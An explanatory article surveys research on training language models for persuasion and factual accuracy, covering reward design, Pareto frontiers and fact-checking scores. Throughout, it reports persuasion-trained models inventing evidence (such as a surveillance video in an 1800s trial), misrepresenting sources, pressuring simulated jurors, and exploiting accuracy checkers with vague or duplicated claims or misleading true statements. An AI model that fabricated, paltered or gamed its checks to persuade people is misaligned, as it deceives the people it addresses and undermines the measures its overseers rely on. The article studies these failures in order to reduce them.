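# Training Language Models to Be Both Persuasive and Accurate: Joint Rewards and the Pareto Frontier

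## What it means to train for persuasion and accuracy together

Developers can train a language model to be persuasive by having it argue with people, or with another model that plays the audience, and rewarding it when the audience's opinion moves the intended way. They can also reward it for making true statements. Joint training combines the two rewards, with the aim of producing a model that changes minds with true claims. The accuracy reward matters because models trained only for persuasion tend to make more false claims.

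Suppose a language model has to argue that the United Kingdom should end private schools' breaks on VAT, the country's sales tax, even if some of the schools then close. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to defend this position, among others, in conversations with British adults. The model could quote a published estimate of the revenue, or make up a survey in which 83% of parents support the change. It could write that experts widely agree the money would make a real difference, a claim so vague that almost nothing could make it false. It could also leave out figures and describe a teacher who buys exercise books for her own pupils.

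Any of the four might convince a reader, so a reward for persuasion alone gives the model no reason to prefer the published estimate to the invented survey. A fact-checker would pass the estimate, reject the survey, and find very little to check in the loose sentence or the story. If the developer adds a penalty for every claim the checker rejects, the model has a reason to drop the survey, but it can replace the survey with the story just as well as with the estimate.

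The choice between these moves comes up wherever somebody wants a model to influence people. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports on a pair of studies, published in *Nature* and *Science*, in which conversations with chatbots shifted political attitudes. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, cite work in which language models negotiated prices, encouraged charitable giving and got people to engage with wellness programmes. Two of their own test settings show how false claims could harm people. In one, a model plays a seller who wants a buyer to view a house, and may lie about whether it has a garage. In the other, it plays a nutritionist advising a tired patient, and could make the tempting but false claim that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy. A patient who follows that advice is worse off,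 and a donor who gives because of an invented statistic has not really chosen the charity on its merits.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model usually gives different answers when asked the same question several times, because it picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. Reinforcement learning uses that variety. The developer has the model write several answers to one prompt, scores each answer, and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. This repeats with other prompts for hundreds or thousands of steps.

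Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the variant that Wei and colleagues used. It judges each answer against the other answers in its group. In the form that *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adopts, the credit $A$ for answer $y_i$ is its reward $R$ minus the average reward of the $N$ answers to the same prompt:

$$A(y_i) = R(y_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(y_j)$$

Answers with positive credit become likelier. Further terms in the formula limit how far the model can move in any one step.

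The table below uses invented numbers to score the four answers about private schools. The reward is the change in the audience's belief, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The right-hand columns show the same answers after the developer subtracts 0.30 from the reward for a false claim.

| Answer | Belief change | Credit | Belief change minus charge | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.075 |
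| Invented survey | 0.50 | +0.20 | 0.20 | −0.025 |
| Loose sentence | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.125 |
| Teacher's story | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | +0.075 |

Without the penalty, training pushes the model towards the invented survey. The penalty removes the survey's advantage, and the published estimate and the story gain equally. Whether the model then cites evidence or tells stories depends on which it already tends to produce and how well the audience responds to each. The table also shows a limit of the method. Training can only reinforce answers that appear in the sample, so it can't reinforce answers that are both true and very persuasive if the model never writes any.

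GRPO needs a single number for each answer. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) describes this as a key limitation because it makes several qualities hard to optimise at once. Subtracting a penalty is only one way to combine persuasion and accuracy in that number.

The score can come from several sources. Wei and colleagues took it almost entirely from a simulated receiver, a language model that plays the audience and outputs a degree of belief in the case. Another source is a reward model, a separate model trained on past examples to predict the score an answer would get. Hackenburg and colleagues built one by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the model talking to the person generated at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection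 did not change the talking model's parameters, so the results are only indirect evidence about what reinforcement learning would do.

Developers can also train a model with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good examples, or with preference optimisation. In preference optimisation, the developer supplies pairs of answers with the better one marked, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) examines how both methods affect a model's persuasiveness.

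### Measuring persuasion

The persuasion effect is the change in an audience's stated belief or attitude that a message or conversation causes, usually measured in percentage points against a control group. In the British experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, because people's answers change between ratings for reasons unrelated to the argument.

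A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 2.94 points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Simulated training mostly uses a different quantity, the belief shift, which is the receiver's final belief minus its starting belief in a conversation. Wei and colleagues write it as $\mu_T - \mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_T$ are the receiver's belief in the desired conclusion at the start and after the last message. In their main setting, a model plays a prosecutor in a historical London trial, the receiver plays a juror, and the belief is the probability that the juror would convict. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1, so the largest possible shift is 0.5 for the neutral juror and 0.9 for the stubborn one. Equal shifts are therefore not directly comparable between the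 two.

A developer can also reward each turn of the conversation separately. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) does this by measuring how much each turn changes the simulated listener's beliefs, which it estimates from the listener model's output probabilities.

A large belief shift in a simulated conversation does not by itself show a large persuasion effect, because the conversation has no control group and the receiver is a program. Wei and colleagues instructed their receiver to revise its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Members of the public get no such instruction, and Wei and colleagues list the gap between simulated and human receivers among the limits of their study. A model trained with a reward based on a simulated receiver may learn what persuades that receiver but little about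 what persuades people.

### Measuring accuracy

A checkable claim is a statement specific enough for a fact-checker to rate as true or false, such as "The change would raise a billion pounds a year." A strict checker would not count "The change would make a real difference" as checkable.

Factual precision is the share of a message's checkable claims that are true. Information density is the number of checkable claims per message or conversation. Precision and density can vary independently. A message with two true claims and no false ones has a precision of 100% and a density of 2. A message with eighteen true claims and two false ones has a precision of 90% and a density of 20, so it contains more correct information but also more errors.

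Across the prompts that Hackenburg and colleagues compared, each additional checkable claim in a conversation corresponded to about 0.30 points more persuasion. Training a model to persuade may therefore lead it to make more claims, and its accuracy will depend partly on how many of the additional claims are true.

The definitions leave open choices that affect the result. Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the claims from each message, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that rule 81% of the claims were accurate, while the average rating was 77. The rule is generous to partly correct claims, since a claim rated 51 counts as much as one rated 100.

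If a message has no checkable claims, $t/n$ is zero divided by zero. Hackenburg and colleagues left such conversations out of their accuracy averages. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models for factual answers rather than persuasion, adds a small constant to the number of claims so that the division always works. An answer without claims then scores zero on that part of the reward. The story about the teacher would therefore be left out of the accuracy average under the first convention, but would score as badly as a message full of falsehoods under the second. A developer who wants to stop a model from retreating into stories would need to choose between these conventions carefully.

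### The Pareto frontier

When models are judged on both persuasion and accuracy, there may be no single best model. One model's result dominates another's when it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable results that no other achievable result dominates. A result on the frontier cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other.

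Five invented models show how it works:

| Model | Persuasion effect (points) | Factual precision | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 95% | No |
| B | 9 | 90% | No |
| C | 8 | 80% | Yes, B is better on both |
| D | 11 | 78% | No |
| E | 10 | 70% | Yes, D is better on both |

No one who cares only about these two measures has a reason to choose C or E. The choice among A, B and D depends on how much accuracy the user would give up for more persuasion, which the table doesn't show.

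Now suppose that a laboratory has only ever built C. It turns up the persuasion reward and gets D, which is 3 points more persuasive and 2 points less accurate. The laboratory correctly reports that this change increased persuasion and reduced accuracy. The result doesn't show that more persuasion must reduce accuracy, because C was never on the frontier, and B is better on both measures. D may not be on the frontier either. None of the other four models in the table dominates it, but a sixth model with an effect of 11 points and a precision of 88% would.

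Going from C to B improves both persuasion and accuracy, which shows that C had room for improvement, not that there is no trade-off between them.

When Hackenburg and colleagues let their reward model choose the replies of two of Meta's open Llama models, persuasion rose and accuracy fell. When they fine-tuned the same models on about 9,000 of their most persuasive conversations, accuracy rose by 4.89 percentage points with no significant change in persuasion (+0.26 points, p = .230). The untuned models were therefore probably not on the frontier, so the first result was probably not movement along it, although it looks that way on its own. This is uncertain because a non-significant result is compatible with a small loss of persuasion.

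Published frontiers also use different measures. Wei and colleagues plot persuasion against the number of misaligned strategies per conversation, counting threats and pressure as well as false information. A model can improve on the second measure by making fewer threats while fabricating as much as before.

### Two questions

Whether a model can be both highly persuasive and highly accurate depends on the shape of the Pareto frontier. If the frontier is nearly square, a developer can have most of both, and the false claims that appear in persuasion training result from flaws in the training. If it slopes steadily, every gain in persuasion reduces accuracy, and somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up. The slope may also vary with the position the model has to defend, since some positions have much better evidence behind them than others.

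A high accuracy score doesn't necessarily mean that a message is honest. Factual precision covers only the claims that a checker can rate, so a model can raise its score by making fewer of them. It can also mislead with claims that are all true, a practice known as paltering. In the private schools case, the model might quote the revenue estimate correctly but leave out the cost of state school places for pupils whose parents can no longer afford the fees. Its precision would be 100%, but the reader would get the wrong picture. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model is being deceptive, either. Wei and colleagues found that their models sometimes judged their own fabricated claims to be true when asked about them, which looks more like error than deceit.

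There is some evidence that a model can learn to bluff even when its reward is based on a reliable check. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is right. It examines when these rewards lead a model to make claims it cannot support, and offers a way to test a reward for this problem before training. Its experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school mathematics. The result has not been tested on open-ended tasks such as persuasion.

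## Training on persuasion alone and what happens to accuracy

In outcome-only training, the developer rewards a model for persuading its audience, regardless of how it does so. Three sets of experiments used this method, or something close to it, and then checked for false claims. The models nearly always became more persuasive. They usually made more false claims too, but the increase ranged from about two percentage points to several times as many fabrications, and in a few tests false claims became rarer. The experiments used different rewards, so their results are hard to compare directly.

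### Where the persuasion reward comes from

The most direct reward is the change in a real person's opinion, because it doesn't assume that a stand-in represents the audience well. It is also slow and expensive to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues needed three studies over about five months to measure the opinions of 76,977 UK participants (42,357 distinct people, since some took part more than once) on 707 political issues. Each conversation lasted nine minutes on average and gave a single noisy number. Reinforcement learning also has to compare several answers to the same prompt, but a person can't repeat a conversation with their opinion reset to what it was before.

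A reward model avoids the problem by learning from past conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on GPT-4o's conversations from the first study, then used it to pick the best of 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second study and the best of 20 in the third.

The gain from this kind of selection depends on how much the candidates differ, so a model that writes nearly the same reply every time gains almost nothing. If the candidates' predicted effects followed a bell curve, the best of 12 would lie on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The eight extra candidates add little. A reward model also makes mistakes, especially on replies unlike those it was trained on. Picking the best of 12 exploits those mistakes only mildly. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model would exploit them much more, because it would change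 the model's replies until they scored highly.

A simulated receiver costs far less than a person and can answer as often as training requires. Wei and colleagues took their cases from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The model playing the prosecutor presents three arguments of about 500 words, and after each one the simulated juror reports its probability of guilt. The full outcome-only reward for a game $\tau$ is

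$$r(\tau) = \mu_3(\tau) - \mu_0 + 0.1\, r_f(\tau)$$

where $\mu_3 - \mu_0$ is the belief shift over the three arguments and $r_f$ is a score for writing in the required format. Every attempt at the same case starts from the same $\mu_0$, so the starting belief cancels out when GRPO compares the attempts. Apart from the format score, the model's credit therefore depends only on how sure of guilt the juror is at the end. Rewarding each turn separately, as *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* does, ties the reward more closely to the message that earned it.

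Sellers and candidates often care more about beating a rival than about how far they move anyone. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) bases its reward on this kind of competition. The model writes two versions of a message, and 20 simulated audience members, each played by GPT-4o mini with its own biography, choose the winner by majority vote. Voting avoids having to interpret a belief change of 0.3, and it produces the pairs of better and worse answers that preference optimisation needs. But it ignores the margin, so a message that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0. It also picks a winner when both messages are unconvincing.

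El and Zou trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

They compared two training methods. In rejection fine-tuning (RFT), the model learns to imitate the winning message, together with the reasoning it wrote beforehand, and the losing message is simply absent from the training data. If $a$ is the product, candidate or article and $m_y$ the winner, training minimises

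$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)$ is the probability that the model gives to the winning message. The second method, text feedback (TFB), is El and Zou's own. The audience members write down their thoughts $t_1, \dots, t_{20}$ before choosing, and the model learns to predict those thoughts as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

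with $\lambda = 1$. A vote shows only which pitch won, while the written thoughts can show which part of it appealed to the customer.

A simulated audience is useful for this purpose only if it resembles people to some degree, and El and Zou tested this for one model on one task. They showed people pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated customers' 55.9%. But preferring one description to another is a weaker effect than changing a political opinion, so the result may not carry over to political persuasion.

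### How much accuracy fell

The mildest form of optimisation had the smallest effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues used the reward model to choose the replies of two open Llama models, the persuasion effect rose by 2.32 points from a baseline of 7.3, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points. At ten claims per conversation, that drop adds roughly one false claim every four or five conversations. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9, and the researchers found it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

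The same procedure did much less for commercial models. Across GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, it added an average of 0.63 points to a baseline of 9.8, and it had no measurable effect in the second study. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, so the reward model had less to choose from. This is consistent with how selection works, since picking the best of several similar replies gains little. It also means that a small effect from selection is weak evidence of what full reinforcement learning would do to the same model.

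A much larger change appeared between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. The two versions are thought to be similar in size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them after the initial stage. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that training rewarded anything like persuasion, but the comparison suggests that a model can become more persuasive and less accurate without its developer trying to make it persuasive.

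Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what a determined campaigner could achieve. They fitted a statistical model that predicts opinion change for each combination of language model, prompt, personal information and training method. They then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, using predictions for conversations held out of the fitting to reduce the risk of picking ones that were persuasive only by chance.

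| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion effect (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed (points) | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Multiplying the averages in the last two rows gives a rough estimate of how many accurate and inaccurate claims each participant read. In the average condition, a participant read between four and five accurate claims and one inaccurate one. In the most persuasive conditions, a participant read about sixteen accurate claims and seven inaccurate ones, which is more than three times as many accurate claims and about seven times as many inaccurate ones. The prompt and the choice of model contributed to this difference along with the reward model, so it doesn't measure the effect of training alone.

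El and Zou did change the models' parameters. They measured success by the excess win rate, which is the share of contests the trained model won against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. To measure accuracy, they gave GPT-4o each message and its source (a product description, biography or article) and asked whether the message misrepresented the source. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (elections and social media).

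| Task and model | Excess win rate, RFT | Excess win rate, TFB | Flagged before training | Flagged after RFT | Flagged after TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.08 | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +6.26 | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +2.41 | +3.04 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.16 | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +5.44 | +7.51 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
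| Social media, Llama | +2.82 | +2.43 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

In five of the six rows, training produced more flagged messages, even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. Some of the flagged claims matter little in practice. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article reported at least 78.

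The best-known figures from this work are relative increases, which look large because the starting rates are so low. The 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media is a real change, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The 57.1% rise in misrepresentation for Qwen in sales is from about 9 pitches to about 15. When GPT-4o assessed the same pitches three times, it flagged 7 of the untrained model's pitches in one run and 10 in another, so much of the increase of six could be noise. The extra false pitches also came with almost no gain in persuasiveness (+0.08).

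Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of the 20 messages they checked for each of the three accuracy probes. That is reassuring about the flagged messages, but ten or so clean messages per probe are too few to detect a 1% false-alarm rate, which would be enough to account for all of Qwen's starting rate in sales.

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the deception figure comes from Llama with text feedback. For elections, it pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but one figure comes from Llama and the other from Qwen. Only the social media figures come from a single run.

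Llama on social media is the exception in the table. After training, simulated readers preferred its posts more often, and the share with disinformation fell by 14.7% with one method and 28.9% with the other, so the two goals did not conflict in this case. El and Zou don't explain this result. Llama started with the highest disinformation rate in the table, so perhaps it had more careless fabrications for training to remove.

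El and Zou found more exceptions when they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, town or country). The models again learned to win. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18.0% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average, and Llama's social media disinformation fell again. El and Zou conclude that populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increase reliably, while the change in disinformation depends on how one specifies the audience. They also measured populism and encouragement of harmful behaviour, which are not questions of factual accuracy.

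Wei and colleagues found by far the largest increase. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B for 100 steps of reinforcement learning on 1,121 Old Bailey cases and tested them on another 100. Against the stubborn juror, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger, close to the maximum possible shift of 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about 1 per game to more than 6.

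The sender's prompt included the instruction "Be honest about what you present." The auditor, another language model, counted a claim as fabricated only if it introduced a specific fact, such as a named person, an object, a document or a date, that appeared nowhere in the numbered evidence for the case. Unjustified inferences and exaggerations did not count. In a trial over a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model presented a handwritten note that nobody had found and a surveillance video from a public house, although the collection of trials ends in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

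After training on trials, Qwen3-8B also made more than twice as many fabrications as before when it played the house seller and the nutritionist, two roles outside the training set. Qwen3-14B showed a similar pattern on the trials. Wei and colleagues had human annotators review the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, and the annotators agreed with 95% of them.

Wei and colleagues counted six fabrications per game, but this figure cannot be compared directly with the 2.22-point fall in accuracy among British participants because they did not report the number of true claims. A game contains about 1,500 words of argument, so factual precision could be anywhere from poor to fairly good. The amount of optimisation also differed. Hackenburg and colleagues picked the best of a dozen replies from an unchanged model, El and Zou trained for one pass over their data, and Wei and colleagues ran 100 steps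 of reinforcement learning. More optimisation may well produce more false claims, but the studies also differed in audience, task and measure.

### Why false claims increase

One explanation is that persuasive models make more claims. In the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation for the open models, whose persuasiveness rose by 2.32 points, and only 0.32 for the commercial models in the third study, whose persuasiveness rose by 0.80. Across all their conditions, differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasion that the conditions produced. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of ones it can state reliably and continue with ones it is more likely to get wrong. On this account, false claims are a by-product of making more claims, and their falsity does not make them more persuasive.

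Hackenburg and colleagues tested in two ways whether inaccurate claims make a model more persuasive. First, they instructed the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. Compared with an instruction to give facts and evidence, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points, but persuasion did not rise (the estimate was a fall of 0.73 points, p = .157). The test is fairly weak, because the instruction barely changed the model's behaviour, and so small an increase in inaccuracy would hardly move opinions in either direction. Second, they compared all the conditions within each study. In no study did they find that conditions with more inaccurate claims persuaded better than others with the same total number of claims.

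The simulated trials point the other way. Wei and colleagues took 8,800 games played by the two Qwen models under various prompts and measured how each of 42 persuasion strategies went with the stubborn juror's final belief. A simple correlation would mislead, since some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts produce better arguments whichever strategy the model uses. They therefore removed the average effect of each configuration $c$ (the model and prompt) and each case $g$ before correlating:

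$$r_k^{\text{adj}} = \text{Corr}(\tilde{x}_{i,k}, \tilde{y}_i), \qquad \tilde{y}_i = y_i - \alpha^{(y)}_{c(i)} - \beta^{(y)}_{g(i)}, \qquad \tilde{x}_{i,k} = x_{i,k} - \alpha^{(k)}_{c(i)} - \beta^{(k)}_{g(i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the juror's final belief in game $i$, $x_{i,k}$ is 1 if the prosecutor used strategy $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the configuration and case effects. Suppose the juror's final belief averages 0.9 in a strong case and 0.5 in a weak one. If we ignore configuration effects, a final belief of 0.7 is 0.2 below expectation in the strong case and 0.2 above it in the weak one.

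Misrepresenting the evidence, inventing evidence and dictating the juror's belief ("I urge you to update your belief") had some of the strongest positive correlations and grew most during training. Some legitimate strategies also had positive correlations, including logical argument and anchoring (setting an early reference point for the juror). So the reward favoured anything that raised the final belief, honest or not, and training amplified whatever the model found. The untrained models already fabricated about one claim per game, so training could reinforce fabrication from the first step.

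These are correlations, and a forceful argument might contain made-up claims but persuade for other reasons. Still, they conflict with the finding that false claims gave no advantage with British participants. Differences between the two settings could explain the conflict.

The first difference is the audience's ability to reject a false claim. Wei and colleagues told the simulated juror that the prosecutor might leave things out, but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true." A juror who follows that instruction must treat an invented note as real. The juror and the auditor were the same model, Qwen3.5-35B. It identified the fabrications as auditor, when it could see the case's evidence, but as juror, without that list, it accepted enough of them to become nearly certain of guilt. British participants had no such instruction, could draw on their own knowledge, and could in principle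 look things up.

The supply of true facts differed too. A model arguing about tax policy can draw on everything it learned in training, so it can add claims without inventing any. In the trials, the evidence is a fixed list, so once the prosecutor has used the helpful items, it can add new facts only by fabricating them. Unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, Wei and colleagues did not control for the number of claims in each argument, so part of the apparent advantage of fabrication may come from having more evidence to present. If so, a preference for arguments with many facts would explain both sets of results. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the simulated juror a way to check the evidence.

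It would also help explain why a stubborn juror brings out more fabrication than a neutral one. After 100 steps of training against the neutral juror, the model used false information in 73% of games, compared with nearly all games after training against the stubborn juror. The trained models raised the stubborn juror's probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.96 on average. If a juror followed Bayes' rule exactly, that shift would take evidence 216 times likelier if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. A neutral juror would need evidence only 24 times likelier to reach the same point. The case file is the same for both, so the genuine evidence falls short more often with the stubborn juror. Wei and colleagues also told the stubborn juror to discount weak or circumstantial points and hold out for decisive, corroborated proof, which the prosecutor can invent.

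In this experiment, a sceptical audience with no way to check claims made the fabrication worse. This is awkward for developers, because a sceptical audience looks like a sensible safeguard.

### Whether the model recognises its own fabrications

A model that fabricates a claim may recognise that nothing in the evidence supports it, which Wei and colleagues call deception, or fail to recognise this, which they call hallucination. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from each model at three stages of training (before the first step, after 50 steps and after 100), taking 100 per stage. They then asked the model, at each of these stages, whether each claim was a true fact about the case. The error rate is the share of fabrications that the model called true.

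They asked in two ways. In the direct version, the model saw only the case, the evidence and the claim. In the other, they replayed the conversation up to just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt the prosecutor with a question to answer truthfully for the record. If a model recognises a fabrication in the first setting but not in the second, its mistake depends on the role it is playing.

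Each version of the model recognised fabrications from later in training more easily than earlier ones, because the inventions had become more blatant. However, later versions of the model made more mistakes than earlier versions on the same set of fabrications. Error rates were also consistently higher when the model played the prosecutor than when it was asked directly.

Some of the fabrications look like deception, since the model called them false when asked, and others look like error. But the distinction is less clear than the definitions suggest. The question directs the model to compare a claim with the evidence, which it may not have done while writing its argument, so a correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that it recognised the claim as false when it wrote it.

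The finding that recognition declines is also hard to interpret because every claim in this test was a fabrication, so the right answer was always "false". A model that had become more likely to answer "true" to anything, perhaps because 100 steps as a prosecutor had made it more assertive, would have made more errors without getting any worse at telling genuine evidence from invented evidence. The higher error rate in the prosecutor's role is ambiguous for the same reason. Testing the models on genuine evidence as well would distinguish these possibilities, and Wei and colleagues did include genuine items when they later trained models to detect fabrications.

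## Turning factual accuracy into a training reward

To penalize a model for false claims, a developer needs an automatic way to find them in every answer the model writes during training. Such methods come from research on training models to answer questions correctly. That research did not involve persuading anyone, so we can only infer that its lessons apply to persuasion.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the method. A model writes several answers to the same prompt, an automatic checker called FActScore scores them, and preference optimisation makes the model more likely to give the higher-scoring answers. FLAME (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also changes the supervised training that comes before preference optimisation. For factual questions, it trains the model on the model's own answers instead of human-written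 ones, because training a model to imitate facts it doesn't know can teach it to make things up.

Both methods collect their scored pairs before training, so the pairs go out of date as the model changes. The more accurate answer in a pair is also often shorter because it has fewer false sentences, so training on these pairs can teach the model to be brief rather than accurate. For a baseline of this kind, *Learning to Reason for Factuality* kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than about 10%.

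Newer methods mostly use reinforcement learning, which scores the current model's answers at each training step and so requires a fast checker. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, took about two minutes per answer. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cut this to under five seconds by running VeriScore's steps in parallel.

### From a message to a set of verdicts

Suppose a message in the private schools debate reads, "It's only fair that private schools pay VAT. About one pupil in sixteen attends them, and the change would raise a billion pounds a year." A checker first splits it into three statements and drops the one about fairness, which is an opinion. It then searches for evidence on the other two and gives each a verdict based on what it finds. A formula turns the verdicts into one number.

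Splitting text into claims is hard because a phrase like "attends them" can't be checked until the checker has worked out what "them" refers to. FActScore splits text into statements that each contain a single piece of information, but its method works only for biographies. SAFE, a later checker, rewrites vague references as a separate step, while VeriScore reads the surrounding sentences as it extracts claims. VeriScore also tries to extract only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. A model can exploit this step by writing vague or unverifiable sentences, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) includes the share of verifiable claims in its reward.

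Extracting checkable claims leaves out much of a political conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 such claims from 668,823 messages, so at least 30% of the messages contained none.

Extraction is also noisy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore's extraction twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. VeriScore sometimes extracted bare song titles as claims, and it counted near-duplicates separately, so a model could get credit twice for calling someone a community leader in slightly different words.

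### A closed file or the open web

The evidence can be a fixed file, as in the Old Bailey experiments, or the whole web. A fixed file makes fabrication easy to spot, because an invented note or witness won't be in it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of check in training, with a language model extracting the claims from a long answer and comparing them with reference material supplied for the question.

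On the open web, a failed search proves much less. The claim may be false, or the supporting page may be obscure, behind a paywall or phrased in words the search didn't match. VeriScore nevertheless gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographical claims against web search results and against the subject's Wikipedia article. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. When Wikipedia was the source, measured precision fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed, even though the answers were the same.

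A developer training a model to persuade could give it a dossier and check its claims against that dossier. This would make fabricated claims easy to catch, but it would also reject true facts that aren't in the dossier and accept any errors that are. Checking claims against the web avoids the restriction to the dossier, but it will still penalize some true claims.

### What each formula pays for

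Suppose message X contains 8 true claims and 2 false ones, and message Y contains 3 true claims and no false ones. Let $n$ be the number of checkable claims and $t$ the number the checker accepts. Factual precision, $t/n$, is 0.8 for X and 1 for Y. A developer could instead add up the true claims and subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the false ones:

$$t - \lambda (n - t)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, X scores 6 and Y scores 3, so the preference reverses. It reverses again once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5, because the penalty for X's two false claims is then larger than the reward for its five extra true ones.

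F1 at K, a score that *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced along with a set of test questions called LongFact, sets a target number of true claims, $K$. It combines precision with $R_K = \min(1, t/K)$, the share of the target that the message reaches, by taking their harmonic mean:

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 \cdot (t/n) \cdot R_K}{(t/n) + R_K}$$

Below the target, this simplifies to $2t/(n+K)$. The table shows both messages' scores under each formula and under an all-or-nothing rule that gives 1 only if every claim passes.

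| Score | X (8 true, 2 false) | Y (3 true) | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | Y |
| All or nothing | 0 | 1 | Y |
| True minus false | 6 | 3 | X |
| True minus three times false | 2 | 3 | Y |
| F1 at 3 | 0.89 | 1.00 | Y |
| F1 at 10 | 0.80 | 0.46 | X |

The formulas differ most in how they treat a claim the model is unsure of. Suppose the model assigns probability $p$ to one more claim being true. Under precision, adding the claim raises the expected score only if $p$ is higher than the message's current expected precision, so the model maximizes its expected score by stating only the claim it is surest of. Under true minus $\lambda$ times false, adding the claim raises the expected score if $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is one half for $\lambda = 1$ and three quarters for $\lambda = 3$. This threshold doesn't depend on the length of the message, and the developer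 can set it directly by choosing $\lambda$.

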